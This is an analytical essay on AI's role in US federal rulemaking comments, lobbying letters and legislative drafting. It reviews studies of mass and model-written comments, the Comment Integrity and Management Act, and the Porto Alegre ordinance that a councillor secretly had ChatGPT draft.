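Federal agencies receive far more comments than they used to, even excluding inflated totals. Marcum and Paine counted the comments published in rulemaking dockets on Regulations.gov and found an average of about 46,000 a year from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million from 2016 to 2025. The earliest figures are less reliable because agencies moved to the site gradually. The counts also leave out agencies with their own systems, so they don't include the FCC's 22 million comments on net neutrality.

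A small number of dockets with very large, organised responses account for most of the growth in comments, and such dockets have become more common. Agencies did not open proportionately more dockets. Published comments on the grant proposal alone equal about 11 per cent of those received on all rules in an average recent year. Brookings' *Democratizing and technocratizing the notice-and-comment process* (2021) points out that most rules still attract very few comments.

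Marcum and Paine describe the distribution of comments per docket as roughly a power law. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in size makes dockets rarer by about the same factor, so very large dockets are unusual but much more common than they would be if sizes clustered around an average. The mean in their data, about 317 comments per docket, is therefore a poor guide to how many comments a typical rule receives.

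These averages can't show whether language models have contributed to the growth. The sharp rise between the first two periods came before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and the last period combines nearly seven years before the release with three years after it.

### How agencies handle a large docket

Suppose the Department of Transportation receives 10,000 comments on the rest-break rule that Ray supported, and 9,000 are copies of one haulage association's letter. De-duplication software groups the copies, so staff can read the letter once, along with anything individual drivers added.

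In its 2021 recommendation, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) suggested that agencies could post a single example of identical comments, or only the parts that differ. It also advised them to count the duplicates in any total they report and to explain how people can check that their comments arrived. Because EPA posts single copies, its dockets appear to have fewer comments than the agency received. The old form could make a docket with few comments appear to have many.

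Staff then answer the arguments, and one answer is enough for all 9,000 copies. That answer can reject the arguments, as Reeve Bull, then the research director at ACUS, explained in Federal News Network's *Agencies are looking for effective ways to deal with mass comments* (2020).

If the association used a language model to write a different letter for each of its 9,000 supporters, the software would probably fail to group the letters. At three minutes each, staff would need 450 hours to read them and would find the same few arguments. Software that sorts by meaning could reduce this work. Salon's *Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI* (2026) reports that agencies have used AI for years to categorise comments, among other tasks.

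### An audit of EPA's rules

An agency can read and answer comments without changing a rule. Fan and Yao's *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026) looked for changes in 36 EPA rulemakings from 2010 to 2022, using 70,075 comments. They used software, including a language model, to divide the rules into separate obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, and match comments to each one. Then they compared the proposed and final versions.

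EPA revised 69.0 per cent of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5 per cent of the others. Comments may have led to these changes, but EPA may also revise controversial rules more heavily for other reasons. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, the odds of revision were about 1.5 times as high for the heavily discussed ones (95 per cent confidence interval 0.83 to 2.87). Attracting more comments could therefore have a substantial effect or none.

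Form letters did not explain the overall difference. About a third of the comments that addressed an obligation belonged to groups of nearly identical letters, but the association was no weaker when Fan and Yao counted each group once.

EPA revised 62.3 per cent of obligations with at least one opponent and 68.3 per cent of those with at least one supporter, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If EPA treated comments as votes, opposition should make an obligation more likely to change, so Fan and Yao take this result as evidence that EPA doesn't simply add up preferences. The evidence is rather weak because the test ignored how many opponents or supporters each obligation had, and some obligations had both.

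Most of the obligations that EPA revised had no comment that Fan and Yao could match to them. Only 684 of the 12,243 proposed obligations had a matched comment, so even if EPA revised all 684, they would make up only 11 per cent of the revisions. Other pressures, such as White House review and the threat of lawsuits, may explain many of the other revisions.

But the audit probably missed many of the most useful comments. More than half of all comments to EPA in this period consisted only of an attachment, a form many organisations use. Fan and Yao's sample included just 1,634 of these. A trade association's 60-page technical submission could have changed several obligations without appearing in the data.

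The study also gives some idea of how well a language model can sort comments by argument. In a test of 100 pairs, each a comment and an obligation, the model largely agreed with human readers about whether the comment addressed the obligation. However, the test only included pairs that a simpler search had already selected, and nobody measured how many relevant comments the search missed. An agency would need to know this before relying on such a system to find significant objections.

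### Proposed remedies and what they would cost commenters

GSA's correction disadvantages honest campaigns. ACUS encouraged organisers to submit one comment with many signatures instead of thousands of identical ones, but the site's total now counts submissions, so a letter with 10,000 genuine signatures adds only one to it. A reader who replied to Haddad and Marcum predicted that groups wanting a high count would tell every supporter to comment separately. This would make commenting harder for supporters, give staff more to process, and lead agencies to lose or discard more comments.

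The same reader had audited attachments from 2005 to 2020 that were said to contain more than 99 comments, and found no inflated numbers from legitimate organisations, which have reputations to protect. The reader suggested letting only official organisations upload comments in bulk, perhaps after giving a tax number. This would allow bulk uploads from the Sierra Club but not from an informal group of neighbours with a petition.

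ACUS also advised agencies to flag comments they identify as computer-generated, or to store them separately. Flagging could help staff if a program had filed thousands of comments, but it might also lead them to take Ray's comment less seriously because he had help with the wording.

In July 2026 a House committee approved the Comment Integrity and Management Act, a bill on some of the same problems introduced by Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) records a vote of 24 to 19, and Legis1 reports that only Republicans voted for it and only Democrats voted against it. Higgins said in the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026) that his concern about identical comments from false profiles predated AI. He also said he had changed the bill to address Democrats' concerns.

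The committee's version, the House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), would require agencies to verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human submitted each electronic comment. Agencies would also have to label mass comments and publish policies on how they post and consider mass and computer-generated comments. The original bill, the House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), would also have let agencies post one sample of a mass comment with a count of the copies. The committee dropped that provision, which would have made dockets easier to read but might have left people unable to find their own comments.

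The bill includes a provision that it does not affect how agencies consider mass comments, but no such provision for computer-generated comments, which it defines as those whose "substance" comes primarily from software. Ray could argue that the substance of his comment came from his own notes, but an agency that saw only the finished text could not verify this. It might then give his comment less weight than a form letter he had signed unchanged.

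Checking that a human submitted a comment doesn't establish who that person is. A CAPTCHA would stop a simple program, but not a consultant who pasted in a model-written comment and signed it with someone else's name. It might also interfere with honest bulk filing. Regulations.gov lets organisations use software to submit many comments, and it isn't clear how an agency would verify that there was a person behind each one.

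Identity checks would deal with false names more directly, but neither the House bill nor ACUS's recommendation requires them. Checks would discourage people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an employee who reports that her company ignores a safety rule. In 2026 the Census Bureau proposed to exclude undocumented immigrants from the population count that determines each state's seats in the House. Some of the people most affected by that proposal would take a risk if they had to prove their identity to comment.

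More detailed advice for agencies is at least a year away. In October 2026, ACUS asked people who have commented on federal rules to describe their experiences by 28 December. According to the National Law Review, the request mentions "algorithmic tools" but not AI. ACUS's earlier description of the project, in Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Update* (2026), mentioned both AI and the contractors that agencies hire to process comments. The full Conference expects to consider the resulting study in December 2027 or June 2028.

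### How many federal comments are AI-written?

None of the studies discussed here measures what share of federal comments is AI-written, and there may be no good estimate. The House bill would require GAO to report, within two years of the bill becoming law, on how common computer-generated comments are.

A researcher could produce an estimate with a text detector, software that judges whether a language model wrote a text. The share of comments it flags would need correcting for its mistakes. If *f* is the share flagged, *p* the share of human comments it wrongly flags, and *t* the share of AI-written comments it catches, then

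AI-written share = (*f* − *p*) / (*t* − *p*)

Suppose a detector flags 5 per cent of the comments in a docket and catches 80 per cent of the AI-written ones. If it wrongly flags 2 per cent of human comments, about 3.8 per cent of the docket is AI-written. If it wrongly flags 4 per cent, the share is about 1.3 per cent. Researchers could measure these false positives by running the detector on comments submitted before ChatGPT's release, though people's writing may have changed since then. The share of AI-written comments that the detector misses would be harder to measure, because people edit AI-written text and models keep changing.

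A detector accurate enough for this estimate could still be too inaccurate to use in deciding which comments to set aside. If people had written all 164,654 comments on the grant rules, a detector with a 2 per cent error rate would have flagged about 3,300 of them as AI-written.

The answer would also depend on whether researchers counted comments or distinct texts. If an advocacy group used a language model to write one form letter and 50,000 supporters each submitted a signed copy, the docket would contain 50,000 AI-written comments but only one AI-written text.

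## Lobbying letters and policy arguments written by models

Any influence the emails to the South Coast board had came from their number. A lobbyist usually sends one letter on a client's behalf, and its value depends on whether it asks for the right thing. In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay, 2023) tested whether a language model could pick out the bills in Congress that affected a company and write to their sponsors.

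### A model as lobbyist in 2023

Nay used text-davinci-003, which was then OpenAI's newest model for developers. For each pairing of a company with a bill, a program filled a prompt with the bill's official title, subjects and summary, along with the company's description of its business from its 10-K, the annual report that listed US companies file with the financial regulator. The model first shortened any bill summary that was too long.

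The first prompt gave the model the role of a lobbyist. The model had to answer yes or no on whether the bill was potentially relevant to the company, explain its reasoning and rate its confidence from 0 to 100. If it answered yes, it received a second prompt to write "a very persuasive letter" to the bill's sponsor, proposing provisions that would make the bill better for the company.

Nay compared the model's yes-or-no answers with the correct ones for 485 pairings. The model was right 75.1 per cent of the time, or about 364 times. A program that always answered "no" would have done almost as well, with 344 right answers, because 70.9 per cent of the pairings were irrelevant. That program would be useless to a lobbyist because it would miss all 141 relevant bills. Overall accuracy doesn't show how many of those bills the model found.

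The model's confidence ratings were too high. It rated its confidence above 90 for 433 of the 485 answers, but only 79 per cent of those were correct. A well-calibrated model would have been right more than 90 per cent of the time, though Nay calls the ratings relatively well calibrated. They did help somewhat to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, since only about 22 of the other 52 answers were correct.

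OpenAI's previous model, text-davinci-002, scored 52.2 per cent, far worse than always answering "no". Nay took the improvement as a sign that models would keep getting better at this work. He also expected much higher accuracy from a model given more information about the company. Both models are now obsolete, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

One bill would have required Medicare to negotiate drug prices with manufacturers. The model correctly identified it as relevant to Alkermes, a drug company, but then wrote a letter in the company's name supporting the bill, a position few drug companies would want to lobby for. The letter praised the negotiations for keeping prices in check and suggested giving manufacturers more incentives to take part.

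Nay then added several sentences to the prompt, telling the model that the company generally didn't want regulation and sought to maximise its profits, and that the model should give "broader reasons" for its proposals instead of the real one. The new letter still supported the bill, but included a request that the negotiators consider the cost of developing, making and marketing a drug. This was closer to what Alkermes might want, though the letter contained no figures or wording for an amendment. The improvement came from Nay, who had worked out what the company wanted and told the model.

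He did not measure whether the letters would persuade anyone. He also says that campaign donations are arguably more influential than any of the tasks he gave the model.

### What agencies copy from comments

Unlike a general request to consider costs, a precise request may save an official the work of figuring out what to change. There is some evidence from federal rulemaking that agencies use the material they are given.

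Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, collected 42.3 million comments to 44 federal agencies from 2016 to 2026, together with 17,198 proposed rules and 22,400 final ones. Of the comments, 30.6 million went to the FCC, and the team has not yet run its full analysis on them. The main results come from about 8.3 million readable comments to other agencies.

The team used language models to split each rule into provisions. A provision is a single obligation, prohibition, condition or exception, such as a limit of 25 gray triggerfish per commercial fishing trip. They also split comments into claims, each making one specific point. For example, a comment from the American Civil Liberties Union on a privacy rule became five claims. They counted near-identical comments once, so a form letter with 50,000 signers contributed one set of claims.

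The team then matched claims to the provisions they concerned. A program picked out pairs with similar meanings, using vectors as Jeff Kao had for the net neutrality comments. A second program discarded the unlikely pairs, and the team used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge the rest. They linked comments to the agency's responses in much the same way. When they tested the method on the FCC's 2017 docket, it recovered 88 per cent of the links that Handan-Nader had established from the FCC's citations.

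One member of the team also reviewed about a hundred of the models' labels and found five wrong. This is weaker support than it appears, because the reviewer saw each label before judging it.

Spangher and colleagues tested whether agencies borrow commenters' wording, using 1,000 cases in which a comment matched a provision of a final rule. The agency had modified the provision since the proposal in 800 cases and added it in the other 200. The researchers used GPT-5 mini to look for phrasing that appeared in the comment and the final rule but not in the proposal.

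It found such phrasing for 10.8 per cent of comments on modified provisions and 26 per cent of those on added ones. The agency addressed the commenter's concern in its own words for another 11.8 and 32 per cent, respectively.

In one example, the Federal Aviation Administration proposed a restricted area of airspace that could be activated on any weekday with seven days' notice. A commenter pointed out that it would be active on fewer than 36 days a year and argued for temporary restrictions instead. The final rule kept the restricted area but limited its use to "no more than 36 days per year", a number that seems to have come from the comment.

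These percentages don't apply to comments in general. The sample included only comments that matched a provision the agency had changed or added, and agencies modified only about 8 per cent of the proposed provisions that the team could trace to a final rule. Shared wording can also come from another source, such as a technical manual that both the commenter and the agency consulted. GPT-5 mini may also have missed some borrowing. A person who checked 70 cases without seeing the labels found borrowing in 80 per cent of the cases GPT-5 mini had labelled as borrowing, but also in most of the cases it had labelled as something else.

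Agencies used the wording of 74 per cent of the comments they accepted, but only 2.6 per cent of those they rejected. So precise wording probably won't win over a hostile agency. But an agency that is willing to change a rule can copy a number, a deadline or an exception into it, which it can't do with a complaint that the rule is burdensome.

### How models' suggestions compare with real comments

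Spangher and colleagues also used 558 of the dockets to build a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. It is meant to show how a model would answer an agency that asked how a proposed rule should change. In practice, each model received a list of the rule's provisions and had to predict the claims commenters would make.

For each of the model's claims, a program found the three most similar human claims in the same docket. Another model, GPT-4o mini, labelled each pair as the same, related, opposing or different, and only "same" counted as a match. The team calculated two scores for each docket and averaged them:

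precision = model claims that match a human claim / all model claims

recall = human claims that match a model claim / all human claims

Suppose a model makes 40 claims about the rest-break rule for truck drivers, and eight of them match something in the docket. Its precision is 20 per cent. If those eight cover 15 of the 50 claims that people made, its recall is 30 per cent.

The team also measured whose positions the models took, using only pairs labelled "same" or "opposing", in which both claims addressed the same point. The agreement rate for a group, such as labour unions, is the share of its pairs labelled "same". The table gives each model's results with a basic prompt.

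| Model | Precision | Recall | Highest agreement | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 20.5% | 27.0% | Government (68%) | Labour (38%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 19.6% | 40.4% | Government (65%) | Labour (48%) |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 37.8% | Industry (68%) | Labour (61%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3% | 33.3% | Government (47%) | Labour (26%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 35.1% | Government (68%) | Expert organisations (40%) |

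Between 18 and 30 per cent of the models' claims matched something a person had said. This percentage is a poor measure of quality because a claim that no human made counts as a failure, even though it could be the most useful point a model wrote. The results also include no precision score for human commenters, who may often make points that nobody else in the docket makes.

Most of the models' unmatched claims resembled a real comment but made a different point. These made up 55 to 63 per cent of all the models' claims, and only 8 to 17 per cent had no similar human claim.

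About 60 per cent of GPT-5 mini's claims were about procedure, compared with 16 per cent of the human claims. Fewer than 1 per cent of its claims drew on experience, compared with about 6 per cent of the human ones. GPT-5 mini nearly always proposed modifying a provision, so it opposed one outright in only 5 per cent of its claims, compared with 30 per cent for people. The models cited a statute in only 1 per cent of their claims, compared with about 16 per cent of real comments, but a one-line claim has less room for a citation than a whole comment.

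The models also spread their attention too evenly. They addressed 78 to 99 per cent of the provisions in a docket, while human commenters addressed 46 per cent and concentrated on a few of those. GPT-5 mini produced around 46 claims whether people had made three claims or more than 12,000. If a client wants one exception, a reader could easily overlook that request among 45 other suggestions.

But the full comments that the models wrote sounded much like real ones. Between 72 and 82 per cent of their ways of framing an argument, and 65 to 80 per cent of their stylistic features, matched those of a human commenter in the same docket. A reader who judged the comments by their tone would therefore overrate their content.

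None of the five models is current. The newest, GPT-5, came out in August 2025, and the team ran it on a setting that limits how much it reasons before answering. Today's models are considerably stronger and would probably write more specific comments. They might not score higher on precision, though, since GPT-5 scored lowest of the five.

### Do models side against labour unions?

Spangher and colleagues conclude that models favour government and industry over labour, and four of the five models had their lowest agreement rate with labour. But the evidence that this reflects a bias in the models is fairly weak.

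Labour was the smallest group, with 170 to 374 pairs for each model. GPT-5's rate was 61 per cent for labour (95 per cent confidence interval 53 to 71) and 68 per cent for industry (66 to 70), so the two rates may not differ. More importantly, other people also disagree with labour's claims. When the team compared human claims from different dockets of the same agency, the agreement rate was 14 per cent for labour and 23 to 36 per cent for other groups. *DOCKET* says in its main text that the models side with labour even less than human commenters do, but its appendix concludes from this comparison that the models are no more opposed to labour than other commenters are.

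The models didn't neglect labour's claims either. After the team corrected for docket size, claims from every group appeared among the matches about as often as expected by chance.

Differences in subject matter explain about half of the labour gap. Three quarters of labour's claims in the benchmark were about safety, compared with 6 per cent of the models' claims. A union that asked a model for a comment without mentioning safety might therefore get a competent letter about something else instead, such as reporting deadlines.

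### Whether a skilled user could close the gap

A lobbyist would tell a model whom she represents, what the client wants and which facts support the case, rather than give it only a list of provisions. Spangher and colleagues tested parts of this approach.

First, they asked each model to write as seven different personas (an industry representative, a union, an advocacy group, an expert, a government body, a law firm and an individual) and pooled the seven sets of claims. Precision rose by at most 2.2 percentage points. Recall rose by 12 to 27 points, mostly because four of the five models wrote three to six times as many claims, so more of them were bound to match something.

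The personas changed which side the models took, sometimes in unexpected ways. GPT-5 agreed with labour 76 per cent of the time when it wrote as a government body and 51 per cent of the time when it wrote as an individual. But writing as a particular group, such as a union, hardly helped a model to reproduce what that group had said. Each persona's claims matched those of its own group 4 to 15 per cent more often than chance, and those of other groups 3 to 7 per cent more often than chance.

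Next, the team tried retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. They built the collection from statutes, studies and figures cited in comments on other dockets, and gave the model the three most relevant items. GPT-5's precision rose from 18.1 to 24.7 per cent, the largest improvement in any of the tests. Its recall fell from 37.8 to 28.6 per cent, so it made fewer points that were absent from the real comments but also missed more of the points in them. For GPT-5 mini, precision rose by less than two points. Giving the models two real comments as examples hardly improved precision and lowered recall.

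In a side experiment, Spangher and colleagues told a model to cite the law. The share of claims that cited a statute rose from 1 to 86 per cent, but the team thinks many of the citations were probably invented. With retrieval, the share was 26 per cent, and the evidence came from real comments. A lobbyist who asks for citations without supplying them will have to check each one, because the harm from an invented statute in a letter to a legislator could outweigh the benefit of using the model.

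Spangher and colleagues conclude that the models lacked information rather than instructions. The retrieval results fit this conclusion, but only one model improved much, and the retrieved facts came from other rulemakings. None of the tests gave a model both a client's position and the client's own facts. The team acknowledges that it tested straightforward prompting, not the best a skilled user could achieve.

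I expect such a user to close much of the gap in specificity. Suppose the haulage association asks a model to comment on the rest-break rule. With no other information, it might write that the agency should consider the burden on small carriers. The association's safety manager could add that drivers on three of its routes can't find legal parking within 40 miles, and that customers will let them rest at the loading dock. The model can easily turn this into a proposed exception for breaks at a customer's dock, in language the agency could copy. But the safety manager would have to know about the parking, ask the customers and choose which exception to request.

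Ray's night outside Toledo, likewise, was in his comment only because he had put it in his notes.

### Whether the arguments persuade people

In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025), Bai, Voelkel and colleagues report three experiments run in November and December 2022 with 4,829 Americans. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading a short message. Some read a message by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 in favour of the policy, and others read a neutral text on a subject such as the history of skiing.

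In the first two experiments, a third group read messages by members of the public. Bai and colleagues offered $100 to whoever wrote the most persuasive message on the smoking ban.

The models' messages raised support for a ban on smoking in public places by 3.6 points and for a ban on assault weapons by 1.8 points, compared with the neutral text. Messages by members of the public raised support by 3.4 and 2.4 points, respectively. The differences between models and people could be due to chance. In the third experiment, which covered a carbon tax and three other policies, the models' messages raised support by 3.2 points on average.

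A shift of two to four points is small but typical of research on political persuasion. Readers rated the models as better informed, more logical and less angry than the human writers, but rated the humans as better storytellers. About 94 per cent of those who read a model's message on assault weapons thought a person had written it.

In an exploratory analysis, the models' messages worked better on people who already favoured the policy, though lobbyists often need to persuade people who don't. Support rose by an estimated three points or so more for a reader who started at 80 than for one who started at 20.

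The experiments can't show how a model compares with a professional lobbyist, because none of the human writers was a professional. They also used models from 2022, and current ones may well be more persuasive. The experiments differ even more from real lobbying in their readers. A member of the public who spends a minute reading a message about smoking has little at stake, while a legislator's aide may know the subject, hear from the other side and have to explain the decision to voters. Kreps and Kriner tested real legislators but counted only their replies.

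A lobbyist can also use a model to tailor a letter to each of 100 legislators very cheaply, and might hope that this makes the letters more persuasive. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither messages customised for the reader nor exchanges with the model were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. However, they studied attitudes to controversial political issues. A legislator may respond quite differently to a letter that gives the number of jobs at a factory in her district.

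### What lobbying firms do with AI

Good evidence about lobbying firms' use of AI is scarce. US lobbyists must report their clients, the issues they work on and roughly what they earn, but not who or what drafted their letters. Surveys cover related professions, and most of the named examples involve tasks other than drafting letters.

In the American Association of Political Consultants' *2026 Member Survey* (2026), 57 per cent said they used AI tools for work at least once a day, up from 34 per cent in 2025. But only 35 per cent of them do issue advocacy, the work closest to lobbying, and the question covered every use of AI, from drafting letters to tidying spreadsheets.

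Some large law firms also have lobbying practices. Bloomberg Government's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026) reports that in 2025, all 40 firms with at least 500 lawyers that gave details of their technology used AI tools made for legal work. The firms reported this themselves, and because the result covers whole firms, it doesn't show whether their lobbyists used the tools.

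In Bloomberg Government's *Lobbyists Flirt with AI While Remaining Cautious of its Promises*, which seems to date from the early period of ChatGPT, Cristina Antelo of the lobbying firm Ferox Strategies said some of her junior staff used AI to monitor and transcribe congressional hearings. People still had to read and edit the results. Other lobbyists in the article said they would resist using AI to write proposed legislation. One, who ran a small firm, thought AI could help him analyse bills faster and compete with larger firms, but worried that clients would want smaller lobbying teams.

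By March 2026, Canadian lobbyists were describing similar limits, according to *AI in lobbying* (Cnockaert, 2026). They said AI saved them time but could not replace strategy or relationships, and Christian von Donat of the firm Impact Public Affairs agreed. Lobbyists have an interest in saying that clients still need them, but they may also be right, since a model can't identify from a bill summary which committee member is looking for a reason to change her vote.

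Canada's lobbying commissioner, Nancy Bélanger, told Cnockaert that the existing code of conduct applies to work done with AI. Lobbyists must act in good faith and take reasonable steps not to mislead officials with the data they share, so a lobbyist who passed on an invented statistic could not simply blame the model.

One organisation has reported results, but for fundraising rather than letters to officials. The political action committee of ASCO, a cancer doctors' society, collects donations for election candidates. In the Public Affairs Council's *How AI Is Reshaping Advocacy and Public Affairs Strategy*, it credits AI with helping its emails raise $26,000 from 68 people, twice as many donors as in 2023. There was no comparison group and 2024 was an election year, so it is hard to know how much AI contributed.

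Officials also use AI to inform themselves. The consulting firm Penta Group surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, and 27 per cent said AI informed their view of a topic, up from 17 per cent in 2025, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026). Six in ten used it daily, most often for background research. An aide who once relied on a lobbyist's two-page summary of a bill can now ask a model to summarize the bill and identify what the lobbyist left out.

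## The Porto Alegre ordinance and chatbot drafting in legislatures

Legislators and their staff also use chatbots to write laws. In June 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre in southern Brazil, asked ChatGPT for a bill about stolen water meters. He submitted the answer unchanged and didn't tell his colleagues where it came from. The council passed the bill unanimously in October, and it became law on 23 November. Six days later Rosário revealed that ChatGPT had written it.

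The council's professional drafters reworked ChatGPT's text of the Porto Alegre ordinance before the vote. *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer* (Jeantet and Savarese, 2023) described the ordinance as apparently Brazil's first legislation written entirely by AI, though "entirely" slightly overstates ChatGPT's role.

### From prompt to ordinance

Porto Alegre's water department, DMAE, often made property owners pay to replace stolen meters. The city council, the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre, has published the exact prompt Rosário wrote to stop this, which is 49 words long in Portuguese. He asked for a municipal bill, originating with the council rather than the executive, that would ban DMAE from charging the owner. South China Morning Post's *City officials in Brazil voted to pass bill that was secretly written* gives the prompt's length as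 about 250 characters, and Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* gives it as 289, perhaps because one count left out the spaces.

ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, produced eight articles and a written justification. This took 15 seconds, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, while Rosário's six-person team would normally have needed several days.

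On 7 June Rosário's office copied the answer into the council's electronic filing system. The justification broke off mid-sentence because ChatGPT had reached its length limit. Nobody in the office noticed, but the council's legislative drafting section did, and on 21 June the office sent a complete justification, also written by ChatGPT. Two days later the drafting section returned its revision of the bill.

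| ChatGPT's article | In the prompt? | What the drafters did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. DMAE may not charge the owner for replacing a stolen meter | Yes | Changed "owner" to "user of the service" |
| 2. DMAE replaces the meter and pays for it | Implied | Merged with article 1 |
| 3. The owner must report the theft immediately | No | Kept, for the user |
| 4. DMAE must replace the meter within 30 days | No | Kept |
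| 5. If DMAE is late, the owner pays no water bills for the period without a meter | No | Kept, reworded |
| 6. DMAE may charge for the meter if the owner's negligence led to the theft | No | Kept, reworded |
| 7. DMAE may issue further rules | No | Cut |
| 8. The law takes effect on publication | No, but routine | Kept |

ChatGPT had written a free-standing law, which the drafters turned into a new article of the 1987 law governing the city's water and sewage services. Neither the prompt nor ChatGPT's articles mentioned that law, so somebody had to know that it existed and that the new rule belonged there. The change from "owner" to "user" could also matter to a tenant who pays the water bill.

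Silicon UK's *Brazilian City Passes Law Drafted By ChatGPT* describes the drafters' changes as minor and stylistic, and The Brasilians' *Porto Alegre Passes Law 100% Written by ChatGPT* says the drafters objected to none of the content. But To Vima's report wrongly states that Rosário put the text to a vote exactly as ChatGPT had written it. The bill that went forward, Rosário (2023), *Projeto de Lei Complementar*, contains the drafters' version. ChatGPT wrote almost all of its justification, including a grammatical error in the last paragraph that translates roughly as "with the this bill".

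### The clauses Rosário hadn't asked for

The press was most interested in the 30-day deadline and the waiver of water bills. Rosário said of the chatbot, which by then spoke in a woman's voice, "Who knows where she got the 30-day thing from!" He told a Brazilian newspaper that the waiver was a good idea and that he had kept it "even though it wasn't mine".

The negligence exception attracted less attention, although it weakened the ban he had asked for. Under the final text, DMAE can still charge a resident whose failure to take "adequate" security measures led to the theft. The text doesn't define "adequate", so a resident and DMAE could easily disagree about whether a meter in an unlocked front yard met the standard.

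In *Fluência sem compreensão*, a research paper from the Brazilian Senate's legislative advisory service, Silva (2026) argues that the 30-day deadline is the most important part of the case. It was a policy choice, he argues, that entered the law although no one had formulated or debated it and no one could explain it. He concedes that legislators have always signed drafts by lobbyists and agencies that contain choices they didn't notice. But a careful reader of those drafts knows who wrote them and can ask who benefits. A chatbot has no obvious interest in the deadline, so the number looks like a technical detail.

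I think Silva is right that nobody reasoned about the 30-day deadline, but calling it a decision nobody made goes too far. Rosário noticed the deadline and chose to keep it. The bill was very short, so any councillor could have seen the deadline and asked why DMAE should have 30 days rather than 15 or 60. The larger omission was that nobody seems to have found out whether DMAE could meet it. Rosário says he had asked the department for help and never got a reply.

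### What Rosário did, and why he kept it secret

Rosário chose the problem and the remedy, and he deliberately picked a dull measure that he expected to pass easily. The unanimous vote is weak evidence of ChatGPT's skill, because the council would probably have passed any competent bill that spared residents the cost of a stolen meter. ChatGPT saved his team a few days of drafting, but the bill took five and a half months to become law.

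He kept ChatGPT's role secret because otherwise, he told Jeantet and Savarese, the proposal "certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote". He thought risking the measure for that reason would be unfair to residents. He also wanted to start a debate about AI in government.

Some of Rosário's colleagues felt deceived. Councillor João Bosco Vaz called for the law's repeal and said Rosário should have talked to the others first. The council's president, Hamilton Sossmeier, acknowledged that no rule prohibited what Rosário had done, but called it a "dangerous precedent" because more complex laws with other kinds of impact might follow. By the next day he had changed his mind, saying that "unfortunately or fortunately, this is going to be a trend". He may be right, but that doesn't address his earlier concern about complex laws.

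Rosário could fairly say that his colleagues had the full text of the bill and approved it on its merits. But if knowing its origin would have made them refuse to vote on it, then the origin mattered to them, and he withheld it for that reason.

He also argued that councillors often copy laws from other cities, and that ChatGPT does much the same with laws on the internet. The comparison is reasonable for the wording, but if Rosário had copied the deadline from another city, he could have asked that city whether its water company managed to replace meters in 30 days.

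### Two bills with disclosed AI drafting

Other legislators were open about using a chatbot. On 27 February 2023, more than three months before Rosário wrote his prompt, a member of the state legislature of Santa Catarina, also in southern Brazil, filed a bill to make the state publish its stocks of medicines every month. A chatbot wrote the first draft, and the member's legal staff revised it before filing. The member announced the chatbot's role from the rostrum when presenting the bill.

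Silva uses the two Brazilian cases to argue that the safeguards around a chatbot matter more than the chatbot itself. He admits that two episodes, partly reconstructed from press reports, can only illustrate this. The contrast between them is also less sharp than he suggests. He classes the Porto Alegre bill as unreviewed by specialists, but the council's account shows that its drafting section revised the text and moved it into the right law. But the section's staff did not know that a chatbot had written the bill, and their job was to fix its form rather than to question a deadline.

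In Massachusetts, State Senator Barry Finegold used ChatGPT in early 2023 to help write a bill regulating AI models, including ChatGPT. He said it "got us 70 percent of what we needed". That figure was his impression, and the other 30 per cent may well have been the hard part. Finegold supported writing bills with ChatGPT as long as everyone knew, and he wanted AI-generated work to carry a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can recognise. By the end of November 2023 the legislature had not voted on his bill.

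### Invented citations and the lawyers who check for them

By 2026 chatbots had become everyday tools in some congressional offices. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Republican aide who writes amendments to spending bills with Microsoft's Copilot. His subcommittee has used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and questions to ask them. Another aide, Broome, uses the chatbot Claude to find a reporter's email address, but she has set herself a rule not to use it to write anything in her boss's name. Many staff members know that the tools occasionally invent bills that don't exist.

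Such mistakes reach the Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers draft bills for the House of Representatives. Silva cites an August 2026 Politico article based on interviews with current and former staff of the office. They said more and more members' offices were sending in AI-written drafts full of unsuitable terms and wrong citations of existing law. Correcting such a draft could take longer than writing the bill from scratch.

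Wade Ballou, who ran the office until 2024, gave an example of an error that is harder to spot than an invented citation. A chatbot defined "state" for a federal programme as the 50 states, which left out recognised tribal nations and the District of Columbia. The definition was clear and grammatical, but it would have excluded people from the programme without anyone deciding to.

The current head of the office, Warren Burke, was more cautious in his budget testimony in March 2026. He expected AI to increase the office's workload, because text from outside takes considerably longer to review, whether a person or a computer wrote it. He didn't say how much of that text came from chatbots. The office had hired many new lawyers, but its lawyers' average experience had fallen by 22 per cent over three Congresses (six years), and the share with less than ten years at the office had risen from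 41 to 58 per cent.

The office had also begun to offer a quicker service that formats a draft without any legal analysis, and more than 200 bills and resolutions had gone through it. Silva worries that some drafts will now come from chatbots. An office that turned down a legal review used to have its own experts or a text that an agency had already checked, but it may now have a chatbot's draft that no lawyer has read. This risk is plausible, but Silva doesn't show that any of these texts came from a chatbot.

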